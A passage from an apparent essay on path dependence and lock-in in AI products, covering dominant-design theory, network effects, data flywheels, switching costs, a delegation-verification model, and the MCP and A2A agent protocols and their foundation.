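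Nuclear power raises a different difficulty because the rival reactor designs never had an equal chance to develop. Robin Cowan's history of the industry, which Puffert summarises, traces the dominant light-water reactor to submarine power plants. During the Cold War, governments valued a quick demonstration of peaceful nuclear power more than a search for the best design. Engineers then gained experience with light water, which made it the sensible choice for each new plant. Cowan argued that other designs might have proved better with the same investment. Liebowitz and Margolis object to a similar claim about early electric cars, because nobody can know what the missing research would have discovered. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that the winning design was best.

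### Limited foresight and unequal gains

The cases of railway gauge and nuclear reactors suggest that the common problem is that people don't know enough when they choose, which is the core of the reply to Liebowitz and Margolis. Puffert argues that imperfect foresight is normal for new products in untested markets. In the example of Arthur's second table, buyers and sellers may both believe that A will stay ahead. Nobody then sells B at a discount, because nobody knows that it is worth rescuing. Liebowitz and Margolis would call the result second-degree path dependence, and therefore not inefficient in any meaningful sense, but people still end up with the worse technology, perhaps for decades.

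David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, adds that path dependence and market failure are separate ideas, and that he did not introduce path dependence out of worry about inefficiency. For policy, he wants economists to ask whether now is the time to intervene in a particular market, which is a different task from looking for old mistakes to reverse. If most errors become visible only after change has become difficult, policymakers who wait for proof will usually act too late.

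The three degrees also don't account for who gains. Puffert notes that when two firms compete to set a standard, the winner may collect large profits and the loser nothing, even if their products are equally good. Total wealth would be the same either way, so Liebowitz and Margolis would call this a harmless first-degree case, though the losing firm, its workers and its customers would have reason to disagree. An AI paradigm that raised output while moving income from employees to the owners of AI systems could likewise look good when judged by total wealth and still be bad for most people.

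The critics' case is strongest on QWERTY and VHS, where the evidence of a better rival is poor. Their general claim that mistaken lock-in is rare is harder to test. If the cost of organising a change always counts against making it, the survival of a bad standard can look like proof that the cost was too high. The coal wagon example shows the need to measure that cost and find out which rules create it.

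### What an advocate of steering AI must show

A drift towards agents is a remediable error only if a better alternative exists, people know of it when they choose, and the gains from changing course exceed the losses. To show that assistants are the better alternative, an advocate must name the tasks and people they would serve better, and compare assistants with agents after similar investment in both. The second condition is also the fifth premise of the argument for early steering, and it is hard to meet because AI's effects are uncertain. For the third, the losses must include the benefits of delegation that people would give up, as well as the cost of the campaign.

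The advocate should also be able to explain why no company is already making money from the better alternative. One possible answer is that nobody owns the assistant paradigm, so a firm that paid to establish it would share the rewards with its imitators. Another is that much of the benefit goes to people who aren't buying anything.

Suppose an agent saves its user $10 on a task but exposes strangers to an expected loss of $15 from accidents, while an assistant saves the user only $4 and harms nobody. Users are content with the agent, but each use leaves society $5 worse off, whereas the assistant would leave it $4 better off. Users would switch for slightly more than $6 a task, and the strangers would gain by paying them that much. But the strangers are scattered and don't know who they are, so no entrepreneur can collect their money. A law that made users pay for the accidents would reverse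 the choice. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, the error is remediable if such a law costs less than $9 a task to run.

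## Dominant designs and whether AI has one

A wrong choice of technology is easiest to correct while several designs are still competing, because few people have yet built their work around any of them. Researchers who study industrial innovation say this competition ends with a dominant design, the product architecture that most producers and users come to treat as standard. Rivals then have to displace that design, though its dominance doesn't prove lock-in, since buyers may simply like it. Whether AI has a dominant design depends on which part of an AI product is being considered.

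### How one design comes to dominate

William Abernathy of Harvard and James Utterback of MIT developed the idea in the 1970s, notably in a 1978 article on how industries mature. In an industry's "fluid" phase, firms sell very different products, often made to order, and compete on what the products can do. Buyers can't yet say exactly what they want. In the "transitional" phase, at least one design is stable enough to sell in volume. By the "specific" phase, a few firms sell nearly identical products and compete on price. Utterback writes in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* that this last phase begins when a dominant design enforces standardisation, as the sealed cooling unit did in home refrigerators.

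Their best-known example is the DC-3, the Douglas airliner of 1936. In a passage reprinted in Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010), they say that no major innovation entered commercial aircraft design until the jets of the 1950s. Manufacturers stretched and refined the DC-3's basic design instead, and airlines' operating costs per passenger-mile fell by another 50%.

In 1990, Anderson and Tushman described this history as a repeating cycle. A technological breakthrough, which they call a discontinuity, opens an era of ferment, when rival versions of the new technology compete. The era ends when one version becomes dominant, and incremental change follows until the next breakthrough. They tested the cycle on the cement industry from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. They counted a design as dominant if one configuration, or a narrow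 range of them, made up more than half of new sales or installations for at least four years.

Where patents weren't a significant factor, a single standard generally followed each breakthrough. The original version of the breakthrough never became the dominant design, and the dominant design always lagged behind the technical frontier. Sales peaked only after a design had become dominant, but most of the technical progress came earlier, during the eras of ferment.

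Both the length of the ferment and the type of firm that set the standard depended on whether the breakthrough built on firms' existing skills or made them obsolete. *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design*, the article that reports the study, predicted a longer ferment when old skills lost their value.

If ChatGPT's 2022 release was the breakthrough for AI products, this pattern suggests that plain text conversation won't be their lasting form. But three industries that make physical goods are weak evidence for such a forecast, especially about software that a company can redesign after selling it.

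### Why firms disappear when a design wins

In *Dominant designs and the survival of firms*, Suárez and Utterback (1995) studied how dominant designs affected firms' survival in six industries. They expected the number of firms to peak around the time a dominant design appeared and then fall. Before that point, producers make many variants in small numbers, so large factories have little advantage. Afterwards, the firms best at making the standard product can grow quickly and undercut the rest. They found that firms that entered before the dominant design were less likely to fail than later entrants.

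*Dominant Designs and The Survival of Firms* describes a dominant design as one that meets the needs of many kinds of user, though a customised product might suit some of them better. Regulation or a government's early purchases can also determine which design becomes dominant. A state can use either method, but most research groups and foundations can't.

Hard disk drives provide the most detailed case. *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (Christensen, Suárez and Utterback, 1996) covers every manufacturer from 1975 to 1990. All 17 firms in the industry in 1976 had failed or sold out by 1990. Another 124 firms entered, and 100 of them failed. The number of active firms peaked at more than 50 in 1983. That year a newcomer, Maxtor, announced the first drive to combine four features that other companies had introduced separately. One was IBM's sealed housing, which kept out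 dust and so allowed denser data storage.

Firms that adopted the main elements of this design were more than twice as likely to survive as firms that ignored them. Standardisation also removed the protection that variety had given high-cost producers. In 1984, the cost of making a 20-megabyte drive differed by as much as 40% between the largest and fifth-largest manufacturers, but by 1990 the gap was less than 5%.

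The best time to enter the market was just before the dominant design emerged. Companies that had entered many years earlier were more likely to fail, perhaps because they had learned to make varied products in small quantities. This suggests that people trying to steer a technology can act too early as well as too late.

### Recognising a dominant design in time

The disk drive's dominant design became clear only in retrospect. IBM introduced the sealed housing in 1973, yet only 12% of the new models launched in 1980 used it. By 1985 the figure was 88%. The choice of motor for positioning the drive's reading heads would have been even harder to predict. In 1982, 42% of new models used a cheap "stepper" motor, but by 1987 most manufacturers had gone back to an older type that allowed finer control.

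Anderson and Tushman's test can't help someone who has to decide during such a period, because a design passes only after holding a majority share for four years. Suárez and Utterback asked industry experts to identify each dominant design, but those experts already knew which products had won. George White argued in 1978 that people could recognise dominant designs early. According to Utterback, White expected such a design to remove a basic technical constraint without adding a strict new one, make other innovations more valuable, open new markets, and build on existing operations instead of replacing them. AI agents probably open new markets and make other software more useful. But their work also needs a lot of checking, and they replace established ways of working, so it is unclear whether they meet White's criteria overall.

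Another objection is that dominant designs may not cause the collapse in firm numbers. The economist Steven Klepper argued instead that increasing returns to research eventually deter newcomers, and a shakeout follows. AcaWiki's *Technological extinctions of industrial firms* summarises a study in which Klepper and Kenneth Simons compared the rival explanations in the car, tyre, television and penicillin industries. They also disputed some of the dominant designs that Utterback and Suárez had named. If Klepper was right, a fall in the number of AI companies wouldn't show that one way of working with AI had won. It might only show that research had become too expensive for small firms.

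Writers also apply the term "dominant design" to different levels of a product. One may mean the whole disk drive and another its motor. Clark (1985), in *Interaction of design hierarchies*, treated a product as a hierarchy of choices in which early decisions set the problems for later ones. If the level isn't stated, someone can nearly always find a standard part and call the design dominant, while a critic can disagree by pointing to a part that is still changing.

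In *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (2006), Johann Peter Murmann and Koen Frenken described a product as a nested hierarchy of systems and parts, each of which can go through its own cycle of ferment and standardisation. Core parts affect many of the product's functions, and peripheral parts affect few. A dominant design exists at a given level when most products at that level share the same core.

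Core parts tend to become fixed because changing them is risky. Suppose a change to a part is equally likely to improve or harm each function the part affects. If the part affects one function, half of all changes are improvements, but if it affects five, only one change in 32 improves them all. Designers therefore leave the core parts alone and experiment with the others. Christensen and colleagues had found much the same in disk drives, where the architecture stayed fixed while manufacturers made radical changes to components such as the recording heads.

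### AI products, layer by layer

An AI product has at least six layers that could settle separately. Sales figures for each layer are hard to find, so the classification below relies on judgement rather than the four-year test.

| Layer | Do rival designs still compete? | What a rival looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Little at the core, but much in its parts | A model that isn't a transformer |
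| Trained assistant character | Little in general products | A forecasting or argument-mapping tool with no persona |
| Chat box | Yes, after a period of dominance | An editor with suggestions, or a shared canvas |
| Loop in which the model calls tools | Some, but designs are converging | A workflow whose steps a programmer fixes in advance |
| Background delegation | Yes | An ambient system that notices and informs but doesn't act |
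| Teams of agents | Yes, with no standard form | One agent with many tools, or a human team with assistants |

The language model comes closest to a dominant design. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that weighs each piece of text against the others. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates their rise to 2017. A short period of competition between transformer designs followed. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, and that October Google released BERT, which filled gaps in text using the words on both sides. BERT set records on 11 language tests, but today's chat assistants use the GPT approach of writing text from left to right. Some researchers still build alternatives, including diffusion models that refine a whole passage at once, but most researchers improve parts of the transformer, much as aircraft makers refined the DC-3.

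The assistant character is easy to overlook because so many products share it. After its initial training, a language model will continue any text. Companies then train it to answer as a consistent, helpful character. This character is also part of the core, since it affects how the system interprets instructions, when it refuses and how it reports its own mistakes.

A rival could use the same language model without the character. For example, a forecasting tool might take a question about next year's wheat price and return a probability, with the evidence that moved it up or down. An argument-mapping tool might lay out claims and objections as a diagram for the user to rearrange. Neither tool needs a character, but a small developer who builds one on a commercial model usually has to work around the character the model already has.

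The chat box is much easier to replace because it affects less of the system underneath. In a code editor, the same model can suggest the next line as the programmer types. On a canvas, a person and a system can edit a document or drawing together. Both designs leave the person in charge of the steps, so they could replace the chat box without displacing the assistant paradigm. Or the chat box could remain as the place where people give orders to agents.

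The tool loop is the cycle of acting and checking that the agent took over from the programmer in the sales-tax example. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites SWE-agent, which handles programming tasks across a whole codebase, as an example of the move from assistance to this kind of work. The alternative is a workflow in which a programmer sets the order of the steps and the model completes each one. A workflow is less flexible but easier to predict. Even if every company adopts the loop, the paradigm will remain undecided, because an assistant can also use it to look up facts before answering a question.

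Background delegation, in which the user hands over a task and returns later, has not yet settled into a dominant design. One plausible rival is an ambient system, which might note that a new clause contradicts an old one while a lawyer edits a contract, and leave the lawyer to decide what to change. Buyers also find it hard to measure what AI does for them, which is typical of the fluid phase. In one randomised trial that Schieferdecker describes, software developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI coding tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved since, but the gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is a reason to distrust early verdicts on which design works best.

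Teams of agents are the least settled layer. Schieferdecker finds no empirically validated standard for organising them, and treats the popular idea of a few people directing swarms of agents as a hypothesis. It is also unclear how agents should divide the work. In one study of multi-agent software development, repeated code review used 59.4% of all tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. A design that needed fewer tokens to check work could change which kind of team makes sense.

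The core layers have therefore largely settled while the outer ones remain open, as one would expect from Murmann and Frenken's account. The choice between assistants and agents lies mostly in the outer layers, which gives some support to the third premise of the argument for early steering. That support is limited because the premise concerns reinforcement, and rival designs can coexist for a while even after one has gained a decisive advantage.

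### Feedback in the software underneath

Some of that reinforcement may come from AI tools themselves. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a cycle in programming languages. Popular languages appear more often in training data, so models support them better. That support could attract more programmers, who write more code for future models to learn from. *Declarative by Design, Assistable Only by Convention* (2026) raises a similar concern about frameworks for building teams of agents. If coding assistants handle one framework well, developers may adopt it regardless of its merit.

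Both papers present this as a risk, not an established outcome. When the cycle favors a popular programming language, it doesn't settle the choice of paradigm, because the language serves assistants and agents equally well. A widely used agent framework could affect that choice, because it makes agents easier to build and helps other designs less.

Schieferdecker comes closer to the paradigm itself with the idea of a "software engineering lottery". The phrase adapts Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", the observation that research ideas succeed partly because they suit the machines available at the time. Schieferdecker argues that firms' existing skills, tools and working documents similarly influence which forms of agent-based software production spread. For instance, a firm with thorough automated tests can let an agent check much of its own work, while a firm without them must pay people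 to read the code. Once firms have adapted their tests, knowledge bases and training to one AI platform, switching becomes expensive. Schieferdecker still sees room to promote alternatives where standards haven't yet consolidated. Schieferdecker's argument is conceptual and draws on Arthur's theory, so the mechanism is plausible but its strength is unmeasured.

### Is an agent an improved assistant or a rival to it?

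Agents share most of their parts with assistants. The language model and the trained character are usually the same, and the user often gives instructions through the same chat box. Schieferdecker describes software work as progressing continuously from occasional assistance through collaboration and delegation towards greater autonomy. If that is right, assistants and agents are earlier and later versions of a single, improving design, and a campaign for assistants would be an attempt to keep an early version.

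The case for rivalry rests on how people's work is changing. Schieferdecker cites a survey that followed professional developers for six months, in which 82% said they spent less time writing code as their work moved towards checking. The share who said some aspect of their working experience had got worse rose from 14% to 27%, though 84% reported higher productivity. Supervising an agent and writing a program are different skills, and a firm that hires and trains for one may neglect the other.

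Anderson and Tushman's distinction between kinds of breakthrough helps reconcile the two views. Agents build on AI companies' existing skills but make many users' existing skills less valuable. If the pattern Anderson and Tushman found among producers also holds for users, whom they didn't study, companies may agree on a standard agent long before workplaces agree on how to use it.

The two views also lead to different predictions. If agents are just better assistants, people should keep choosing the steps themselves only in tasks that agents can't do reliably. If agents and assistants are rivals, some people will go on choosing the steps even in tasks that agents do well, because they want to learn or must answer for the result. Agents still make enough mistakes that caution alone could explain why people hold back, so current behaviour can't yet show which prediction is right.

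Technically, the agent is an extension of the assistant, but it is a rival way of dividing work. Because a new way of dividing work can use the same technology, alternatives are easier to supply than the disk-drive case might suggest. A start-up can build an argument-mapping tool or an ambient editor on an existing model without displacing the transformer. But it depends on the companies that control the core layers, and if they train their models mainly for long, unsupervised tasks, those models may become less useful to people who want to choose the steps themselves.

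## Network effects, data and switching costs in AI products

Rival designs can coexist even after the contest is decided, so it is better to judge how strongly adoption reinforces the leader by examining the sources of that reinforcement. In AI products, it could come from other users, developers who build connected tools, usage data, economies of scale, stored memory and settings, users' skill, or the way companies organise their work.

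Network effects attract new users, while switching costs mainly make it harder for existing users to leave. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain that network effects arise when users want to be compatible with other people, and switching costs arise when they want their own purchases to be compatible with each other. Arthur's model requires each adoption to raise the payoff for the next adopter, which switching costs alone don't do. They can even shrink a leader's market share. A company that charges old and new customers the same price may prefer to keep it high and profit from existing customers, which lets cheaper entrants win the new ones (Klemperer 2005, *Network Effects and Switching Costs*).

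### Other users and connected tools

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, described products that become more useful to each person as more people use them. This network effect is direct when users gain from each other's presence, as on a telephone network. Chatbots have little direct effect, since a chatbot's answer to a tax question is not better just because the user's neighbours use the same chatbot. But colleagues gain from sharing projects and saved instructions, which ties a team to a vendor.

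Agents could have a stronger direct network effect if they deal with each other. An agent can arrange a meeting sooner when the other person's agent replies immediately, so each new user would make delegation more useful to the rest. This would tie people to one vendor if agents can exchange messages only with others from the same company, or to working through agents in general if all agents can exchange messages.

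A network effect is indirect when more users attract more suppliers of something that goes with the product. In Klemperer's example, buyers of computer hardware benefit from each other because a larger market encourages more and better software. The AI counterpart to that software is a connector that lets a system search a firm's files or place an order. A connector that works with only one company's product favours that vendor, while shared connectors probably favour the agent paradigm, since agents can act through them and assistants mostly look things up. Shared connectors are also the closest thing in AI to the bonus that each earlier adopter adds in Arthur's model. Developers who expect agents to spread will build for them before the users arrive.

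### When data protects a leader

A data flywheel is a loop in which using a product generates data that improves it, which attracts more use. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish between across-user learning, where one customer's data improves the product for others, and within-user learning, where it improves the product only for that customer. For example, a thermostat that learns when its owner gets up is no more attractive to other buyers. Within-user learning creates a switching cost, but only across-user learning can create a network effect.

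Even learning across users protects a leader only under demanding conditions. Hagiu and Wright explain in *Is knowledge power?* that extra data must remain valuable when the product already has many users, and must not go out of date quickly. Rivals must also be unable to copy the improvements or buy substitute data. TikTok's recommendations meet these conditions fairly well, since no outside source records its users' tastes. Speech recognition no longer meets them. Each user once had to train the software, but better algorithms and public data sets let many companies offer versions that worked for almost anyone.

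General chat looks more like speech recognition. Competitors can train on public text, pay people to rate answers, and train a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), which reports a survey from late 2025, found no statistically distinguishable difference in satisfaction between users of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, although ChatGPT had far more users. If chat data gave the leader a large advantage, we would expect its users to be more satisfied.

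The flywheel may be stronger for agents because rare failures matter more. If a task has 20 steps and any error ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such tasks. At 99% it finishes 82%, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%. Records of unusual failures therefore stay valuable long after the agent has learned the common cases. Hagiu and Wright make the same point about driver-assistance systems, where the last fraction of a per cent of accuracy may be worth more than all the earlier gains. A company that keeps such records to itself gains an advantage over other vendors. If its rivals can copy the resulting improvements, all agents get better and the paradigm as a whole gains the advantage.

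The search engines and social networks of the 2000s make data look more powerful than it usually is. *Contested Ground* (2025) describes how those companies had both strong network effects and data feedback. Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, argue that people often credit the data with protection that came from the network effects. In their model, an entrant with less data but more to learn can afford to subsidise its first customers, and the firm that creates the most value overall wins. But when customers face switching costs, they may all stay with the incumbent even if another firm would create more value, because each expects the others to stay and the incumbent's product to keep improving.

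### The cost of building a model

A leading model is expensive to train but inexpensive to provide to one more customer. If training cost $1 billion, a company with 100 million users would need $10 from each to recover it, and one with 10 million users would need $100. Vipra and Korinek (2024) concluded that these economies of scale push the market for the most capable models towards concentration, but they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

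Later data fits the second half of that forecast especially well. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models, and from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The number of companies and groups creating models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Models with openly available weights cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, but accounted for less than 30% of use. Buyers evidently value something besides price and test scores, though this hasn't given any company a secure lead. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in the year.

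Economies of scale limit the number of vendors but don't directly favour assistants or agents, because one model can serve as both. They might favour agents indirectly. Agents usually process far more text per request than assistants, so they bring in more revenue where companies charge by the amount of text processed. That gives companies a reason to train their next models for long, unsupervised tasks.

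### Stored memory and the decision to switch

A user should switch products when the expected gain exceeds the switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer include in that cost whatever the user has invested in one seller and would have to invest again in another. For AI products, this includes the preferences, personal facts and past conversations a system has stored.

In an illustrative case, an analyst whose time is worth $60 an hour could save 20 minutes a week with a rival product. The analyst expects this advantage to last 10 weeks, until the present supplier catches up, so the expected gain is $200. Switching would take two hours to re-enter stored information and three hours to learn the new product, at a cost of $300, so the analyst stays. If an import tool cuts the two hours to 15 minutes, the cost falls to $195, slightly less than the gain, and switching becomes worthwhile. Rapid progress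 has a mixed effect on switching because it produces better rivals more often but shortens the time for which each one is better.

Anthropic added such an import tool to Claude in early 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds*, the user copies a ready-made prompt into the old chatbot, which lists everything it has stored about them, and then pastes the list into Claude. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced a similar feature for Gemini in March. Gemini users can also upload a full chat history exported from ChatGPT or Claude, although this may take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

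Vendors have more reason to help users switch to their product than to help them leave it. Users can currently move their stored memories to a new chatbot because the old one will list them on request, but this transfers only what the old chatbot can put into words. Still, memory that fits in a text file does little to tie a user to a vendor. Stored memory matters less to the choice of paradigm, but it can make delegation itself more convenient, because an agent that has recorded which actions its user approves can ask fewer questions next time.

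### Many people use several products, but mainly one

A user can open a second account, try a rival product on one task and keep the old one for the rest. Of the 170 active users who gave Awan and colleagues complete answers about which chat products they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the previous six months, and 52.9% had used three or more. The researchers recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit, so the general public probably uses fewer.

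Firms also experiment, but they split their use less evenly. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms put over 90% of their use through one model. The figures count models rather than suppliers, so they include firms that use two models from the same company.

The same pattern may explain two contradictory estimates of ChatGPT's position. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that users were increasingly choosing Gemini. Figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4% of the market, Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3% (*ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude*, Monavista Daily, 2026). But *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives ChatGPT over 81%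 of visits to six chatbots in September.

Sensor Tower's percentages match the products' user numbers, which were 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. On that measure, a person who uses ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month counts once for each, so ChatGPT's share can fall even if it loses no users. The two estimates are compatible if many people have added a second chatbot but still use the first for most of their chats. In that case, vendor lock-in is weak in that people can easily go elsewhere, but habit keeps most of their use in one place.

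First experiences may contribute to that habit. In Awan and colleagues' survey, people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. Familiarity could explain the gap, but people who change products also tend to be harder to please.

### What experienced users learn

Skill is another investment that a user may have to repeat after switching products. Anthropic (2026) studied Claude conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged the longer-standing users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. Those users might have brought easier tasks, so the company also compared users within the same narrow type of task, and the gap fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when the company also controlled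 for the model, country and kind of use.

Either learning by doing or selection could explain this. Early users may have been more capable to begin with, and people who got poor results had probably left before the study. Separating these explanations would require comparing the same people over time.

If the gap reflects learning, much of the skill should transfer to another vendor. Someone who has learned to give clear background and question a doubtful answer can do so in any chatbot. The skill transfers less well between paradigms, because supervising an agent is a different skill. Anthropic found that longer-standing users of its chat product worked with Claude over several rounds more often than newer users did, and handed over whole tasks less often. This suggests that experience with chat can strengthen the assistant paradigm. The evidence is limited, though, because programmers have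 been moving their work from the chat product to Claude Code, and those who most like to delegate may have left the sample.

### Company workflows and cheap migration

Companies have more to lose by switching than individuals do. *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, an article by the economics consultancy Fideres, argues that once a firm has built its work around one supplier, a competitor must be dramatically better to justify the move. The article also raises the possibility that AI tools will weaken this lock-in. A coding agent could rewrite the connections for a new supplier, test them and fix what breaks, reducing a year's project to a few weeks.

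How far this helps depends on how much of the cost lies in software. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a firm would pay $500,000 to replace its supplier of agents, with $350,000 going to software and $150,000 to staff training and security checks. If coding agents cut the software cost by 80%, the total falls to $220,000. A rival that offered savings of $300,000 would now win this customer, which it could not have done before.

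Now suppose the firm wants to stop delegating and have its staff choose the steps again. It needs only $50,000 of new software, but $600,000 to hire and train people who can do the work. Coding agents reduce the total from $650,000 to $610,000. The counter-argument is therefore persuasive for vendor lock-in but much weaker for paradigm lock-in. Cheap migration may even strengthen the agent paradigm, because the firm migrates by delegating more work to agents. But cheap software also makes it easier for small developers to connect non-agent alternatives to a firm's existing systems.

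Besides their own switching costs, firms face what Farrell and Klemperer call "collective switching costs", which arise when early adopters' choices constrain later ones. If a law firm's clients have come to expect a first draft within an hour, the firm could lose business by returning to slower methods, even if its lawyers are ready to change.

### When delegation pays for each person but not for everyone

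Lost skill matters in a different way if it lowers the quality of everyone's work. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's payoff function to include this possibility. The payoff from a way of working, A, is

*U*<sub>A</sub> = *P*<sub>A</sub>(*n*<sub>A</sub>)/*C*<sub>A</sub> + *rn*<sub>A</sub>

Here *n*<sub>A</sub> is the number of people who work this way, *P*<sub>A</sub> is the quality of the results, *C*<sub>A</sub> is the effort needed to get them, and *r* is the gain from each other person who works this way. The last term is Arthur's, but making quality depend on adoption is new. When A is delegation, *P*<sub>A</sub> may rise at first, but it falls past some threshold because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to evaluate results. Skill affects the payoff only through quality.

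Hila uses "delegation" to mean accepting an AI system's output with little or no checking. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer unread is delegating, while someone who gives an agent a task and reviews the result carefully is checking. The model therefore applies to both chatbots and agents, though agents take more unseen steps that people can fail to check.

An example with invented numbers shows the dilemma. Suppose a profession has about 100 people, and each way of working is scored by quality per unit of effort. Careful checking gives a quality of 90 for 15 units of effort, a score of 6. Delegation gives a quality of 80 for 10 units, a score of 8, but its quality falls steadily to 55 as everyone adopts it. Each person who works the same way adds 0.01 to the score, for a total of 1 if they all do.

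| | Everyone else checks | Everyone else delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from checking | 7 | 6 |
| Payoff from delegating | 8 | 6.5 |

Each person gains by delegating, whatever the others do, so they all delegate and end up with 6.5. They would have had 7 if they had all checked. Hila calls the result of this prisoner's dilemma "delegation lock-in".

The outcome depends heavily on *r*. If *r* is zero, delegation in this example stops spreading when 80 people delegate and 20 still check, because its quality has then fallen to 60 and both ways of working yield 6. Hila also considers a mixed outcome plausible, but because some users care more about accuracy or understanding and colleagues can hold each other to standards. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate *r* or how fast quality falls. Without those measurements, the model can show how delegation could lock in, but not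 whether it is doing so.

It does suggest why timing could matter. Hila proposes that institutions change the payoffs, for example through audits or penalties for unchecked work. In the table, a penalty slightly above 1 would keep everyone checking from the start. Suppose instead that the profession delegates for years, and its members get so out of practice that checking takes 20 units of effort. A lone checker would then get 4.5 against a delegator's 6.5, and the penalty would have to exceed 2.

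## Standards battles and the protocols that connect AI agents

A connector strengthens a whole paradigm only if many companies' products can use it. That requires a shared protocol, and two now lead in AI. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links a model to tools such as a calendar or a database, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another. Companies have often fought expensive battles over such standards, but here most of the large ones soon joined the same organisation.

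### How standards contests are won

The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian wrote a guide for companies in standards battles, *The Art of Standards Wars* (1999). They list seven assets that help a company win: control of an installed base, intellectual property, the ability to innovate, a head start, manufacturing skill, strength in complementary products, and reputation.

The installed base, meaning the people who already use compatible equipment, decided the American contest over colour television. In 1950 the federal regulator approved a system from CBS that existing black-and-white sets couldn't receive. CBS's rival RCA kept selling black-and-white sets while its engineers worked on a colour signal that those sets could also display. Each sale added another set that couldn't receive CBS's colour broadcasts, which made the CBS system harder to adopt, and in 1953 the regulator approved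 the compatible system instead.

Buyers want the standard they expect other buyers to choose, so Shapiro and Varian advise companies to recruit allies early and to publicise how popular their product is or will be. Allies can also supply what a company lacks, as JVC's manufacturing partners did for VHS.

A company must also decide how much control to keep. In Shapiro and Varian's formula, its reward is the total value the technology adds to the industry multiplied by the company's share of it. A company that keeps 40% of a $1 billion market earns $400 million. If giving up control cut its share to 5% but led to wider adoption that made the market worth $10 billion, it would earn $500 million.

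Some standards battles end with a gateway, a device that lets rival systems work together. In the 1890s the rotary converter allowed power stations that produced direct current to join alternating-current networks. Direct current still lost, but the owners of direct-current equipment didn't have to scrap it at once. Gateways reduce the cost of having backed the losing standard, so they make an early lead less decisive.

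### How a model uses a tool through MCP

MCP connects a client, part of the program a person uses, to a server that offers tools. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather service as an example. Suppose a user in a chat product asks whether to take a coat to New York.

The client first requests the server's list of tools. The server returns one called "get_weather", with a description and the input it needs, a city name or zip code. The client passes this list to the model, which selects the tool and fills in "New York". The client then sends the call to the server, which reports that it is 72°F and partly cloudy. The client passes this result to the model, which tells the user to leave the coat at home.

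All of the model's calls to the weather service go through the client, which can stop and ask the user first. The server can also pause a call by returning a request for more information, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this feature to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data, according to the July 2026 release announcement on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

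### How one agent delegates to another through A2A

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes a planning agent that needs a toll-free driving route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport. Another company runs an agent that can find one. The company publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in.

The planning agent reads the card, picks a connection method that both sides support, and sends its request in ordinary words. The routing agent creates a task with an identification number and marks it submitted, then working. To follow the task's progress, the planning agent can check it periodically, keep a connection open, or supply an address for updates. When the route is ready, the routing agent attaches it and marks the task completed. It can also pause the task if it needs more information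 or authorisation.

The planner never learns which maps the routing agent consulted or in what order. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists this "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, since companies may not want to reveal how their agents work. The routing agent may well use MCP to reach its maps, so the two protocols complement each other, but they divide the work differently. An assistant can use MCP to look up a fact for someone who still chooses the steps, whereas a party that delegates through A2A sets a goal and leaves the steps to the other agent.

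### Competitors join one foundation

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. Google released A2A in April 2025 and in June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation. A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable version, in March 2026. MCP's maintainers released an incompatible revision in July, and A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

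The Agentic AI Foundation's backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. It had fewer than 40 members at its launch (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026), 190 in May (TechIntelPro, *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*, 2026) and 247 by 13 August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). On 22 October the foundation announced that it had reached 305, with recent arrivals including Mozilla, the Gates Foundation and the US standards agency NIST (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

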